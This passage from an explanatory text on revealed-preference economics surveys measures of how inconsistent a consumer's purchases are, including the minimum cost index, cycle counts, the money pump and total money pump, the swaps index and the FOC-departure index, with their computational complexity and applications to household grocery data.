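This equals the average Varian cut for the same data, but the two measures can differ. On the trips with apples, flour and rice, the cheapest removal takes out the comparisons of flour over apples and rice over apples, at a cost of 2 each. The index is therefore 4/30, or 0.133, while the average Varian cut is 0.1. Halevy and colleagues explain that a single cut to the apple budget eliminates both comparisons, whereas the minimum cost index counts the cost of each comparison separately.

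The difference can become very large in long data sets. If the agent with 99 purchases of one kind and one of the other buys 99 bundles that differ by tiny amounts, each bundle makes a separate comparison. The odd purchase then conflicts with 99 others, and each conflict costs about 0.2 to remove. The total is 19.8 out of 100 spent, so the minimum cost index is about 0.198, while the average Varian cut for the same purchases is about 0.002. With fifty purchases of each kind there are 2,500 conflicting pairs, and the index is about 5, or 500 percent of everything the agent spent. So although the index is expressed as a share of spending, it does not estimate the share that the agent wasted, and comparisons across data sets of different lengths need care.

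### Counting independent cycles

Another approach is to count the cycles themselves, but a plain count grows very fast, and much of it is repetition. If three purchases all contradict one another, they form five cycles: three contradictory pairs and two loops through all three purchases, one in each direction. Adding up the comparisons in the three pairs and subtracting those in one loop leaves exactly the comparisons in the other loop, so that loop adds no information to the other four cycles.

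Caradonna's *inconsistency rank*, from a 2026 working paper, counts cycles but leaves out those that other cycles imply. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, describes the rank as the number of cycles in a basis, a set of independent cycles from which one can construct all the others. Caradonna also proved that if the agent faces a rich enough variety of choices, any cycle of more than three choices implies that shorter ones exist, so long cycles mostly repeat the information in short ones.

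Kader uses bases of this kind for a different purpose, but his formula indicates how much repetition they remove. If n purchases all contradict one another, a basis contains (n − 1)² cycles. For ten purchases, that is 81 cycles, compared with over 1.1 million in total.

A count of independent cycles still doesn't measure how much money was at stake, and it can exceed the number of mistakes. The two cycles on the apple, flour and rice trips are independent because they share no comparison, but discarding the apple trip removes both.

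### Why exact values are hard to compute

Afriat's index takes a fraction of a second to calculate because there is only one number to adjust. Calculating the other indices requires choosing among combinations of purchases or comparisons, and each added purchase or comparison doubles the number of combinations.

Computer scientists study these problems using a graph with a node for each purchase and an arrow from x_t to x_s whenever x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s. If there are no ties, the data set satisfies GARP exactly when the graph has no cycle, which is a path along the arrows that leads back to its starting point. Computing the Houtman–Maks index then means finding the smallest number of nodes whose deletion leaves no cycle. This is the *directed feedback vertex set* problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows as a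 power of its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

With enough goods, purchases can produce any graph, including the hard ones. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, shows how. The agent buys one unit of a different good each time, always at a price of 2. If the graph has an arrow from one purchase to another, the other good is priced at 1 on the first occasion. If there is no arrow, it is priced at 3. (The three shopping trips in the first section follow this method for a graph with a single cycle.) Removing any comparison then costs 1, so the minimum cost index gives the smallest number of arrows that must be deleted to break all cycles. Finding that number is also NP-hard, so computing the index is too.

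Cherchye and colleagues proved that the Varian index is also hard to compute. According to Halevy and colleagues, the same work shows that no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the correct value unless P = NP.

Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, showed that computing the Houtman–Maks index is fast with two goods but already NP-complete with three. With two goods, every cycle contains a contradictory pair of purchases, so it is enough to delete at least one purchase from each pair. This is hard for graphs in general, but they proved that the pairs arising from two-good budgets always form a perfect graph, for which fast methods exist.

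Economists have often settled for approximations. A procedure by Varian quickly finds efficiency levels at which the choices satisfy GARP, but it usually lowers those levels more than necessary. Alcantud and colleagues work through an example with four purchases, each costing 1, and tabulate the cost of each bundle at each observation's prices.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 1.50 |
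| Prices 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Prices 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Prices 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Varian's procedure gives the levels 0.91, 0.67, 0.6 and 0.4, a total cut of 1.42. The better of the two refinements leaves the fourth budget alone and reduces the total to 0.82. But cutting only the first budget to just below 0.91 and the second to just below 0.85 is enough, for a total of only 0.24. The remaining comparisons all run from higher-numbered bundles to lower-numbered ones, so they cannot form a cycle. Part of the gap arises because the refinements must satisfy GARP at the reported levels, ties included, while the index is an infimum and need not satisfy GARP at its own levels.

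An exhaustive search works for short data sets. Halevy and colleagues ran an experiment in which 203 people each made 22 choices. Since 22 choices have only about four million subsets, they could compute the Houtman–Maks index exactly for everyone. They computed the Varian index exactly for 186 people. They then tried data from an earlier experiment in which 47 people each made 50 choices, which have about a quadrillion subsets. They could not find the exact Houtman–Maks index for 7 of these people. They computed the Varian index exactly for 34 people and approximated it well for 4, but got no reliable value for the other 9.

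These failures can bias research because the people with the most cycles are the hardest to score. Leaving them out would make a group look more consistent than it is.

### Solving realistic cases with integer programs

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst cases, and real data sets are usually much easier. Dean and Martin took advantage of this by translating their problem into *minimum set covering*, a standard task for which engineers had already written efficient software. On simulated data, their method could handle data sets about ten times as large as economists' earlier methods could.

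In *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, Demuynck and Rehbeck (2023) formulated the Houtman–Maks index, the average Varian index and the minimum cost index as mixed-integer linear programs. These are problems of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers.

The Houtman–Maks index shows how the translation can work. Give each observation a switch a_t, which is 1 if the purchase stays and 0 if it goes, and a utility number u_t between 0 and 1. Let ε be a very small positive number. The program then maximizes the sum of the switches subject to two kinds of constraint:

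- If x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s, then u_t ≥ u_s − (1 − a_t).
- If it is strictly revealed preferred, then u_t ≥ u_s + ε − 2(1 − a_t).

When a switch is 1, the last term vanishes, and the utility numbers must satisfy the comparison. When it is 0, any utility numbers between 0 and 1 satisfy the constraint, so the comparison has no effect. In the running example, setting both switches to 1 would require u_1 ≥ u_2 + ε and u_2 ≥ u_1 + ε, which is impossible, so the best solution keeps one purchase.

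A solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on how many purchases can stay. It then fixes the switches one at a time and abandons a line of search as soon as that line's upper limit is no better than a solution it already has, so it doesn't have to try every combination. The minimum cost index would use a switch for each comparison instead of each purchase.

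Demuynck and Rehbeck tested their programs on data from published experiments, and every computation took less than three seconds. For data sets of that size, economists no longer need to base their choice of measure on how easy it is to compute. A much longer and very inconsistent record could still be too hard for the solver.

### What the minimum cost index found in household purchases

Dean and Martin applied their index to 977 households in the Denver area. For two years from February 1993, a marketing firm had recorded the packaged food and drinks that these households bought. On average, removing comparisons worth 0.16 percent of a household's total spending was enough to eliminate every cycle. For the least consistent household, the figure was 2.68 percent.

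Dean and Martin also simulated households that faced the same budgets but chose at random, and the simulated households averaged only 0.45 percent. The real households were more consistent than the random ones, but much of their good score came from budgets that gave them little opportunity to contradict themselves.

Dean and Martin also found that households with more than one head were more consistent than those with a single head, although one might expect two people with different tastes to contradict each other more often. They found some evidence that households headed by people under 40 were more consistent than those headed by people aged 40 to 59.

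They then pooled the purchases of 30 households, as if a single consumer had made them all. If the households had the same preferences, the pooled purchases should still be nearly consistent, but the index rose to about 12 percent. Some increase is expected, because a longer record contains more comparisons for every dollar spent. But pools of simulated random households scored only 8.12 percent, so the real pools were less consistent than random choice. Because each household was fairly consistent individually, Dean and Martin concluded that the households' preferences differed.

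Even for a single household, they use "irrational" only as shorthand for choices that no stable utility function explains. A family whose tastes change during the two years can violate GARP for sensible reasons. The researcher can also create violations by combining different products into one category, even if the original purchases were consistent.

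## Money that could be extracted from an inconsistent buyer

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by knowing and exploiting an inconsistent buyer's choices. Economists call such a buyer a money pump. The minimum cost index, by contrast, can exceed 100 percent of an agent's spending, so it does not correspond to any sum the agent could have lost.

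In the running example, the agent buys x1 at the first prices and x2 at the second. Suppose a trader starts with one x1, and each time sells the agent the bundle it wants and buys the other on the market.

| Occasion | Trader sells to the agent | Trader buys on the market | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prices | x1 for 1 | x2 for 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second prices | x2 for 1 | x1 for 0.8 | 0.2 |

At the end, the trader has an x1 in stock again and has gained 0.7. The agent spent 2, so the money pump index is 0.7/2, or 35 percent.

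The agent pays the trader what it would have paid in a shop and gets the same bundles. The trader profits only by buying each bundle when the agent buys the other one. Kader describes the same sum as fees for exchanges. An agent who owned x2 at the first prices would pay at least 0.5 to exchange it for x1, because it bought x1 when it could have had x2 for 0.5 less. At the second prices it would pay at least 0.2 to switch back. It would then own x2 again and be 0.7 poorer.

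For a cycle of k purchases, in which x_1 is directly revealed preferred to x_2, x_2 to x_3, and so on until x_k is revealed preferred to x_1, the index is

[p_1·(x_1 − x_2) + p_2·(x_2 − x_3) + … + p_k·(x_k − x_1)] / [p_1·x_1 + p_2·x_2 + … + p_k·x_k].

The three shopping trips form a single cycle through apples, flour and rice. The trader gains 1 on each trip while the agent spends 2, so the index is 50 percent. Every link in the cycle adds to the total, whereas Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link. A data set with several cycles has an index value for each, and Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed reporting their mean or median.

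### Two years of supermarket purchases

The researchers applied the index to checkout records from four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city. The records cover 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993 and fourteen product categories, such as coffee, eggs and ice cream. Because households sometimes stock up when a product is cheap, the researchers combined purchases into 26 periods of four weeks. They treated all package sizes of a brand as one good and dropped brands that lacked a price in some period, which removed about an eighth of the purchases.

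Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP. Of these, 395 had at least one contradictory pair of periods, so checking longer cycles identified only one more violator. But a typical violator had only two contradictory pairs out of a possible 325.

The violations were also fairly small. Among households that had them, the index averaged about 6 percent, or about $12.80 of the average household's $213 monthly spending on food.

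The index is a share of spending only in the periods that belong to the cycle, so it does not imply that these households lost $12.80 every month. Two contradictory pairs involve at most four of the 26 periods. At average spending, a trader could have made about $51 from those pairs in two years, or roughly 1 percent of the household's food budget.

Echenique and colleagues report that the index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households. The evidence is stronger for the differences by income and household size. In their regressions, the differences by age and education are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

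Households could also have violated GARP because their tastes changed with the seasons. To check, Echenique and colleagues divided all purchases into ice cream and other food, and compared periods in different seasons. If people want more ice cream in summer, contradictions between summer and winter should be larger than those between two cooler seasons. But the index averaged 1.52 percent between summer and winter, less than the 2.16 percent between winter and spring. This is weak evidence of stable tastes, since stores tend to cut prices when demand peaks, and lower summer prices could hide a seasonal change in tastes.

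### Could wrong prices explain the violations?

The researchers used shelf prices, although about 14 percent of transactions took place at some other price. They did this because the records included a coupon only when someone redeemed it, and testing GARP also requires the prices of things the household didn't buy. A household could therefore have been consistent at the true prices and still appear to violate GARP.

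Echenique and colleagues used the money pump to test statistically whether errors in the recorded prices could explain a household's apparent inconsistency. For two purchases, the trader's profit is (p_1 − p_2)·(x_1 − x_2). The test assumes that each recorded price is the true price plus a normally distributed random error. It also assumes that the household was rational at the true prices and that an extra dollar was worth the same to it on both occasions, so that the multipliers λ in Afriat's inequalities are equal. Adding the two inequalities then shows that the profit at the true prices is zero or negative. The profit at the recorded prices can therefore be no larger than the errors' contribution, (ε_1 − ε_2)·(x_1 − x_2). If the typical size of an error is known, the distribution of this contribution is known too, and the test rejects rationality when the observed profit is too large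 to have plausibly come from that distribution.

The test used the standard deviation of coupon discounts, 1.11 cents per unit, as the typical error. With that value, it rejected rationality for none of the observed violations. It rejected rationality for about 5 percent of them only when the assumed error was a fifth as large.

The study shows only that modest pricing errors could account for the violations. The test uses an upper limit on what errors could contribute, so it rejects less often than its nominal 5 percent rate and can miss real inconsistency. The assumption about the extra dollar is less of a worry here, because if it were false, a rational household could produce a larger profit than the test allows for. That would lead to too many rejections, and there were none.

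### Too many cycles to average

With 26 observations there are about 4.4 × 10^25 potential cycles. Echenique and colleagues looked only at the 95,225 cycles with up to four purchases. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that computing the exact mean or median is NP-hard, which makes some such shortcut hard to avoid.

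*Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* (Smeulders, 2015) sets out the full proof for the mean, which uses the mean index to count cycles. The proof starts with any set of purchases and adds two that contradict each other but form no cycle with the rest. It computes the mean index, then alters the two added purchases so that their cycle's index rises from, say, 0.1 to 0.2 while every other cycle stays the same, and computes the mean again. If the mean has risen by 0.001, there must be 100 cycles in total. A fast way to compute the mean would therefore also be a fast way to count the cycles in a graph, which computer scientists already knew to be at least as hard as any NP-hard problem of the kind in the previous section.

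Smeulders and colleagues proposed reporting the maximum and minimum index over all cycles, which a computer can find without listing the cycles. A cycle has an index above some level r exactly when the saving in each comparison, minus r times the spending on that occasion, adds up to more than zero around the cycle. Standard algorithms quickly find such a cycle if one exists. Repeating this check at different values of r narrows down the maximum, and a similar search finds the minimum.

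For the 396 violators, the maximum averaged 9.4 percent and the minimum 3.4 percent. The two numbers coincided for about a fifth of the households, as they must when there is only one cycle, but for many others they were too far apart to give a precise estimate of the mean. The whole computation took a few seconds.

Kader estimates the mean itself by sampling. Each sample puts the household's purchases in random order and builds a basis of independent cycles of the kind described earlier. The basis contains every pair of purchases and every run of three or more that are consecutive in that order, with the last linked back to the first. For 26 purchases, that makes 625 cycles, which a computer can check almost instantly. The estimator discards the cycles that don't violate GARP and averages the index over the rest.

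Kader weights each cycle by the inverse of how often cycles of its length appear. A plain average would give longer cycles too little weight, because a pair appears in every basis but a longer cycle appears only when its members happen to be neighbors in the right order. In one of his examples, three purchases form two contradictory pairs, with indices of 0.25 and 0.125, and one cycle of three, with an index of 0.2. The pairs appear under all six orderings of the purchases and the cycle of three under only three, so the cycle gets twice the weight of each pair. The weighted average over all six orderings equals the mean of the three indices, 0.192.

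Checking every ordering of 26 purchases is infeasible, but about 1,230 random orderings per household were enough on average. The estimated mean index for the 396 violators was 6.07 percent, compared with 6.10 percent when Kader counted only cycles of up to four purchases, so the original shortcut had changed the result very little. For 75 households the maximum and minimum coincided, so the true mean was known, and the estimator reproduced it every time.

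This doesn't contradict the proof that the exact mean is hard to compute. If a data set had violations only in very long cycles, random orderings would hardly ever contain one, and the number of samples needed would be impractically large. In supermarket data, however, most violations involve only two purchases.

### The trader's best plan

Lanier, Polisson and Quah point out in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024, revised 2026) that a trader would exploit the most profitable combination of cycles and ignore the others. The mean includes the ignored cycles, so even when it is calculated exactly, it isn't the amount a trader could make. It can also rise when a small change in the data removes some violations.

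The maximum can also be misleading. In an example of theirs, an agent buys one unit of a different good on each of four trips, always for 4. (The names of the goods are added here.)

| Trip | Apples | Bread | Cheese | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, agent buys apples | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2, agent buys bread | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3, agent buys cheese | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4, agent buys dates | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

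There are three cycles: apples and dates yield a profit of 5, apples and bread yield 4, and cheese and dates yield 4. A trader who picks the cycle worth 5 uses up the first and last trips and can't profit from the other two trips. Exploiting the two smaller cycles together yields 8, half of the agent's total spending.

The *total money pump* is the profit from the best plan of this kind. A plan σ assigns to each occasion t a bundle x_σ(t) for the trader to buy, using every bundle exactly once, so that the trader's stock ends as it began. Then

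total money pump = the largest value, over all plans σ, of the sum over t of p_t·(x_t − x_σ(t)).

In other words, the total is what the agent spent minus the least it would have cost to buy the same bundles in a different order. In the running example, the agent could have saved 0.7 by swapping its two purchases. If the agent makes the first purchase 99 times and the second once, it can swap only one pair, so the total is still 0.7, but out of 100 spent. The index for that pair remains 35 percent. If the agent makes each purchase 50 times, the total is 35 out of 100.

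### Wasted utility, measured in money

Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump also measures how far the agent falls short of maximizing utility, for two kinds of utility maximizer.

One kind of agent has *quasilinear* utility. It values bundles in money and tries to maximize U(x) − p·x, the value of the bundle minus its cost. If a bag of coffee is worth $5 to the agent and costs $3, buying it makes the agent $2 better off. The agent has no fixed budget, but stops buying when another unit would cost more than it is worth. An extra dollar always has the same value to the agent, however much it has already spent.

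The other kind of buyer aims for a total utility over all occasions, U(x_1) + U(x_2) + … , and can move money freely between them, so it may buy less at one time and more at another.

For any data set, the following three amounts are equal:

- The total money pump.
- The smallest possible overspending by the additive agent, meaning the amount it spent beyond the least that would have reached the same total utility.
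- The smallest possible waste by the quasilinear agent, meaning the highest net utility it could have had on each occasion minus what it got, added over occasions.

"Smallest possible" again means under the well-behaved utility function most favorable to the agent. Allen and Rehbeck had introduced the measure of wasted quasilinear utility in 2021 and shown how to compute it by linear programming. Their program assigns each bundle a utility u_t and each observation a waste ε_t of zero or more, and makes the total waste as small as possible subject to

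u_s − u_t ≤ p_t·(x_s − x_t) + ε_t for all s and t.

These are the Afriat inequalities with every multiplier λ set to 1 and slack added. In the running example, they become u_2 − u_1 ≤ −0.5 + ε_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −0.2 + ε_2. Adding them gives ε_1 + ε_2 ≥ 0.7, so the least total waste is 0.7, the same as the trader's profit. Any split of the 0.7 between the two purchases is consistent with the inequalities, so the calculation does not identify which purchase was the mistake.

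### The proof by optimal transport

The waste is at least as large as the total money pump. On each occasion the agent could have bought the bundle that the trader bought, so the best available net utility is at least the net utility of that bundle. The agent and the trader bought the same bundles in a different order, so when we compare their total net utilities over all occasions, the utilities cancel and only the difference in cost remains, which is the trader's profit.

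One can show, using optimal transport theory, that some utility function makes the waste no larger than this. A standard problem in that field is to deliver bread from bakeries to cafés at the lowest total cost. Here each occasion is a bakery, each bundle is a café, and delivery from t to s costs p_t·x_s. The cheapest set of deliveries is then the trader's best plan.

Suppose a carrier offers to buy the bread at bakery t for v_t and sell it at café s for u_s. The carrier wins the business only if its markup, u_s − v_t, is no more than p_t·x_s, the cost of delivering directly. By Kantorovich duality, the highest total markup the carrier can earn equals the lowest total delivery cost.

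Let u_s be the utility of bundle x_s. The limit on markups requires v_t to be at least u_s − p_t·x_s for every bundle, so the lowest allowed v_t is the highest net utility available among the observed bundles at prices p_t. The agent's actual spending minus the total markup equals the sum of v_t − (u_t − p_t·x_t) over all t, which is the wasted utility. This waste is smallest when the total markup is highest. By the theorem, the smallest waste equals actual spending minus the lowest delivery cost, which is the total money pump.

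In the running example, one solution is u_1 = 1, u_2 = 0.5, v_1 = 0 and v_2 = 0.2. The total markup is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, the cost of buying the bundles in the cheaper order. On the first occasion both bundles have a net utility of 0, so the agent wasted nothing. On the second, the agent bought x2, with a net utility of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, when x1 would have given 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the waste was 0.7. The function U(x) = min_t (v_t + p_t·x) extends these utilities to every other bundle, and on each occasion none of those bundles has a higher net utility than the better of x1 and x2.

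A similar argument applies to the additive agent. Rearranging its purchases saves the amount of the total money pump and leaves its total utility unchanged. Under the utility function just constructed, no other set of purchases would reach the same total utility for less than the rearranged set.

Lanier and colleagues use duality to extend the result from finite lists of prices and purchases to distributions of them. In this setting, the same calculation can recover a quasilinear agent's utility function, even if the agent misperceives prices in certain ways.

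### A stricter standard than GARP

If no rearrangement saves money, the total money pump is zero and the purchases satisfy *cyclical monotonicity*. Purchases satisfy it exactly when some well-behaved quasilinear utility function explains them, and exactly when some well-behaved additive utility function does.

Every data set that satisfies cyclical monotonicity also satisfies GARP. In a revealed preference cycle the trader never loses on any link and gains on at least one, so a violation of GARP always produces a profit. Some data sets satisfy GARP but violate cyclical monotonicity, because a trader can lose on some links and still profit overall. The festival household from the discussion of Afriat's index is an example.

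| Occasion | Trader sells | Trader buys | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prices | (1, 1) for 2 | (2, 2) for 4 | −2 |
| Festival prices | (2, 2) for 8 | (1, 1) for 4 | 4 |

The total money pump is 2. In Afriat's theorem, GARP allows each observation its own multiplier λ, while cyclical monotonicity requires the same multiplier for all. The three observations from Polisson and Renou need unequal multipliers, so they fail cyclical monotonicity: buying b's and c's bundles in the opposite order would have cost 12 instead of 13.

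The 2024 version of the paper also defines a constrained total money pump, for a trader who must not lose money on any occasion. It is zero exactly when GARP holds. If the agent also may not spend more on any occasion than it actually did, the constrained pump equals both the least overspending and the least waste. Linear programming computes it quickly. It is 0 for the festival household and 8 for the four trips above.

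### A trader who does not exist

These trades are hypothetical. The trader would have to know the agent's choices in advance, store goods between occasions and resell them at no cost. An agent who kept paying to exchange x2 for x1 and back again would probably notice. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and take no side in the debate about whether such traders would drive inconsistent buyers out of a market.

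However, the total money pump measures a loss that doesn't depend on a trader. The agent would have saved 0.7 by buying each bundle on the other occasion. Noticing a trader's scheme would stop it, but would not recover savings the agent had already missed.

Not knowing later prices at the time of the first purchase doesn't excuse a quasilinear agent, because it doesn't have to plan ahead to save money. It only compares the value of each bundle with today's price, and if it does this correctly every time, no rearrangement of its purchases would have been cheaper.

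An agent can have a positive total money pump without making a mistake, because it may have good reason to value bundles differently on different occasions. A household preparing for a festival has good reason to buy more even when prices are high, and one whose income has fallen has good reason to value a dollar more than before. Changes in income cannot explain a positive constrained pump, because on every occasion in the trader's plan the agent could have afforded the other bundle with the money it spent that day. In that case, the agent is inconsistent unless what it wanted from the goods themselves changed or the data contain an error.

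## Measures of the distance between actual and optimal choices

Money can be a poor measure of how bad a choice was. Suppose every dish on a menu costs $10, and a diner with $10 to spend picks the one they like least. Cutting the budget by a cent makes every other dish unaffordable, so the mistake barely affects Afriat's index. Some economists have therefore tried to measure how far the choice itself was from an optimal one.

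### Counting the better alternatives

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, count the better alternatives that the agent passed over. Given a ranking of all alternatives from best to worst, each choice scores the number of alternatives on its menu that rank above it. These are the alternatives that would have to swap places with the choice to make it the best on the menu. The *swaps index* is the average score under the ranking that makes this average smallest:

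swaps index = the smallest value, over all rankings, of the sum of f(A, a) × (number of alternatives in A that rank above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the agent faced menu A and chose a. The following record of 100 lunches puts names and numbers to one of their examples.

| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | soup | 49 |
| Pasta, salad | pasta | 49 |
| Soup, pasta, salad | pasta | 1 |
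| Soup, salad | salad | 1 |

If the diner ranks soup first, pasta second and salad third, only the last two rows contain mistakes, and in each the diner passes over one better dish. The index is 2/100, or 0.02. Every other ranking puts pasta above soup or salad above pasta, so it requires at least 49 swaps. If the diner had taken salad instead of pasta from the full menu, the total would rise from two swaps to three. Calculating the Houtman–Maks index would mean discarding two lunches in either case.

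Apesteguia and Ballester treat the best-fitting ranking as an estimate of what the agent wants. That ranking can contradict the direct evidence about two dishes. This diner never chose soup when salad was available, so a rival criterion by Bernheim and Rangel ranks salad above soup. The swaps ranking puts soup first because the diner chose soup over pasta or pasta over salad at 98 lunches.

The estimate is correct under a fairly weak condition. For every two alternatives, the agent must have chosen the better one at least as often as the worse one from the menus that offered both. To see why, take any ranking other than the true one. Somewhere in it, two neighbors are in the wrong order. Exchanging them adds a swap each time the agent chose the worse one with the better one available, and removes a swap each time it did the opposite. The total therefore can't rise, and repeating the step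 leads to the true ranking. (Another ranking may do equally well unless the data include every possible menu.)

The condition holds for an agent who misjudges each alternative by a random amount, or who usually picks the best one and occasionally picks another at random. It can fail for an agent who often overlooks good alternatives.

### The axioms behind the count

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index and its multiples are the only measures that satisfy seven axioms. Three of these are fairly mild. Small changes in the data must have small effects, the score must be zero exactly when one ranking explains every choice, and pooling two data sets must never give a lower score than the weighted average of their separate scores. The other four do more to determine the formula:

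- **Piecewise linearity:** the possible data sets divide into as many groups as there are rankings, and within each group the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts.
- **Ordinal consistency:** when a few choices from one menu go wrong in otherwise consistent data, the ranking of dishes that are not on that menu doesn't matter.
- **Disjoint composition:** choosing salad when soup and pasta are also available counts as much as choosing it once over soup and once over pasta.
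- **Neutrality:** renaming the alternatives doesn't change the score.

Disjoint composition breaks each mistake into pairs, neutrality gives every pair the same weight, and piecewise linearity lets the pairs add up.

Neutrality is the easiest of these to dispute. It treats passing over a slightly better dish as being as serious as passing over a far better one. Counting the better dishes passed over also makes the same choice of lunch look worse if the menu lists four versions of the better dish. Apesteguia and Ballester offer a version without neutrality, in which some mistakes can weigh more than others.

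### From menus to budgets

A budget contains infinitely many bundles, so counting no longer works. Chen and colleagues instead use the area (or volume) of the part of each budget that is better than the chosen bundle. They add these areas over all purchases and choose the well-behaved utility function that makes the sum smallest.

In the running example, each budget is a right triangle with legs of 1 and 2. Its area is 1, so the area of any region inside it equals that region's share of the budget. If x1 = (0.4, 0.8) is at least as good as x2, then buying x2 was a mistake, because the agent could have afforded bundles with more of both goods than x1, and these are better than x2. Within the budget from which the agent bought x2, they fill the triangle with corners (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.2). This triangle's area is ½ × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 percent of the budget.

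If x2 = (1, 0) is better than x1, then buying x1 was the mistake. The bundles in x1's budget with more of both goods than x2 fill the triangle with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.5), which is 25 percent of that budget. The index is the smaller figure, 0.04.

Each small triangle is a scaled-down copy of the whole budget. The agent could have saved 20 percent by buying x1 instead of x2, so the triangle's sides are 20 percent as long as the budget's and its area is 0.2² = 4 percent of the budget's area. With ten goods, the same saving would guarantee a region only 0.2¹⁰ the size of the budget, about a ten-millionth. Scores from data sets with different numbers of goods are therefore hard to compare. Raw areas also give large budgets more weight, since doubling spending on two goods quadruples the area. Dividing by the size of each budget removes this extra weight.

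Like the other measures, this one gives a lower limit. If the agent's utility is 0.5g + h, where g and h are the quantities of the two goods, 75 percent of the budget was better than x2. The share can be close to 4 percent only if the agent has rather odd tastes. Economists usually assume *convex* preferences, under which a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. Every mixture of x1 and x2 would then be at least as good as x2, and the part of the budget better than x2 would have to include the whole triangle between x1, x2 and (0.4, 1.2), which covers 12 percent of the budget.

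### Relaxing the first-order conditions

With convex preferences, one can also judge a choice by the trade-offs the agent was willing to make at that point. The *marginal rate of substitution* is the amount of one good that would just compensate the agent for a small loss of another, per unit lost. When an optimizer buys some of both goods, this rate equals the ratio of their prices, an equality called a first-order condition.

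Suppose apples and pears both cost $1, but 0.8 of a pear would make up for the loss of an apple. The agent could give up one apple, buy 0.8 of a pear, and spend the remaining 20 cents on a fifth of an apple. It would be better off without spending more, so the original choice was not optimal.

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, allow the two rates to differ by a limited amount:

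1 − ε ≤ (marginal rate of substitution) / (price ratio) ≤ 1/(1 − ε).

When ε = 0, this is the ordinary condition. In the fruit example the quotient is 0.8, so ε must be at least 0.2, the fraction of an apple that the agent could have gained. The *FOC-departure index* is the infimum of the values of ε for which some utility function with convex preferences satisfies these limits at every purchase and for every pair of goods.

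The measure divides one rate by the other so that the result doesn't depend on units. Measuring milk in quarts instead of gallons changes both rates by the same factor, which cancels, but it would change the angle between the two sets of trade-offs. For two goods, this requirement and a few similar ones provably leave only one way to order departures from the condition. They don't settle how to combine several purchases. The measure uses the purchase with the largest departure, as Afriat's does.

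In the running example, if x1 is at least as good as x2, moving from x2 toward x1 gives up 0.6 of the first good for 0.8 of the second, and with convex preferences this can't make the agent worse off. So at x2, at most 4/3 units of the second good would compensate the agent for one unit of the first. At market prices the agent could have got 2 units, and 4/3 is two-thirds of 2, so ε must be at least 1/3. If x2 is at least as good as x1, a similar calculation for the purchase of x1 shows that ε must be at least 5/8. The index is the smaller of these two bounds, 1/3.

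The same number measures how badly the agent would have to misjudge relative prices. If the agent thought the second good cost 0.75 when the true price was 0.5, x2 could have been its best choice. A trader could buy that good for 0.5 and sell it to the agent for 0.75, turning each dollar into $1.50. De Clippel and Rozen prove that this version of the index gives the same number even without convex preferences, but the version based on trade-offs needs convexity. Without it, one could always draw indifference curves with the right slope at each purchase, and every data set would score 0.

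### Why the index is at least one minus Afriat's

An agent with these mistaken prices could have wasted at most a third of its money on x2. It thought that x2 cost 1, so any bundle it liked as much must also have cost at least 1 at the mistaken prices. At the true prices, the cheapest bundle that meets this condition contains only 4/3 units of the good whose price the agent overestimated, and it costs 2/3.

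The argument works for any number of goods. If the agent's perceived relative prices are within ε of the true ones, the cheapest bundle that could be as good as the agent's choice contains only the good it overprices most. That bundle costs at least a share 1 − ε of what the agent spent. Every purchase is therefore cost-efficient at level 1 − ε, and the Afriat index is at least 1 − ε. It follows that the FOC-departure index is at least one minus the Afriat index.

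It can be larger, as in the example, where the two numbers are 1/3 and 0.2. An agent with the right trade-offs at x2 for ε = 1/3 may not be willing to keep trading at the same rate until it has none of the first good. If it becomes less willing along the way, it wasted less than a third.

De Clippel and Rozen computed both measures for the 1,182 Dutch adults in the portfolio experiment described earlier. Their index was strictly larger than one minus Afriat's index for over three-quarters of the participants, and among these the most common gap was around 0.2. The rank correlation between the measures was 0.85, but they ranked about 15 percent of pairs of participants differently by consistency.

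The FOC-departure index also works when prices are not constant, as with progressive income taxes. In another example, a worker who earns $25 an hour puts in 1,000 hours one year and takes home $20,000. The next year, under a different tax schedule, the same worker puts in 2,500 hours and takes home $37,500. In each year, the worker could have chosen the other year's hours and take-home pay and had money left over.

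The extra 1,500 hours brought in $17,500, or $11.67 an hour. If the worker liked the first year's option at least as much, an hour of leisure was worth at least $11.67 in the second year, when the last hour of work paid only $8.33 after tax. This is a departure of nearly 29 percent. Attributing the error to the first year instead would give 30 percent, so the index is the lower figure. Afriat's index has no single definition here because one could shrink the whole budget proportionally or reduce only the hours available, and the results would differ under progressive taxes.

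### The smallest change that restores consistency

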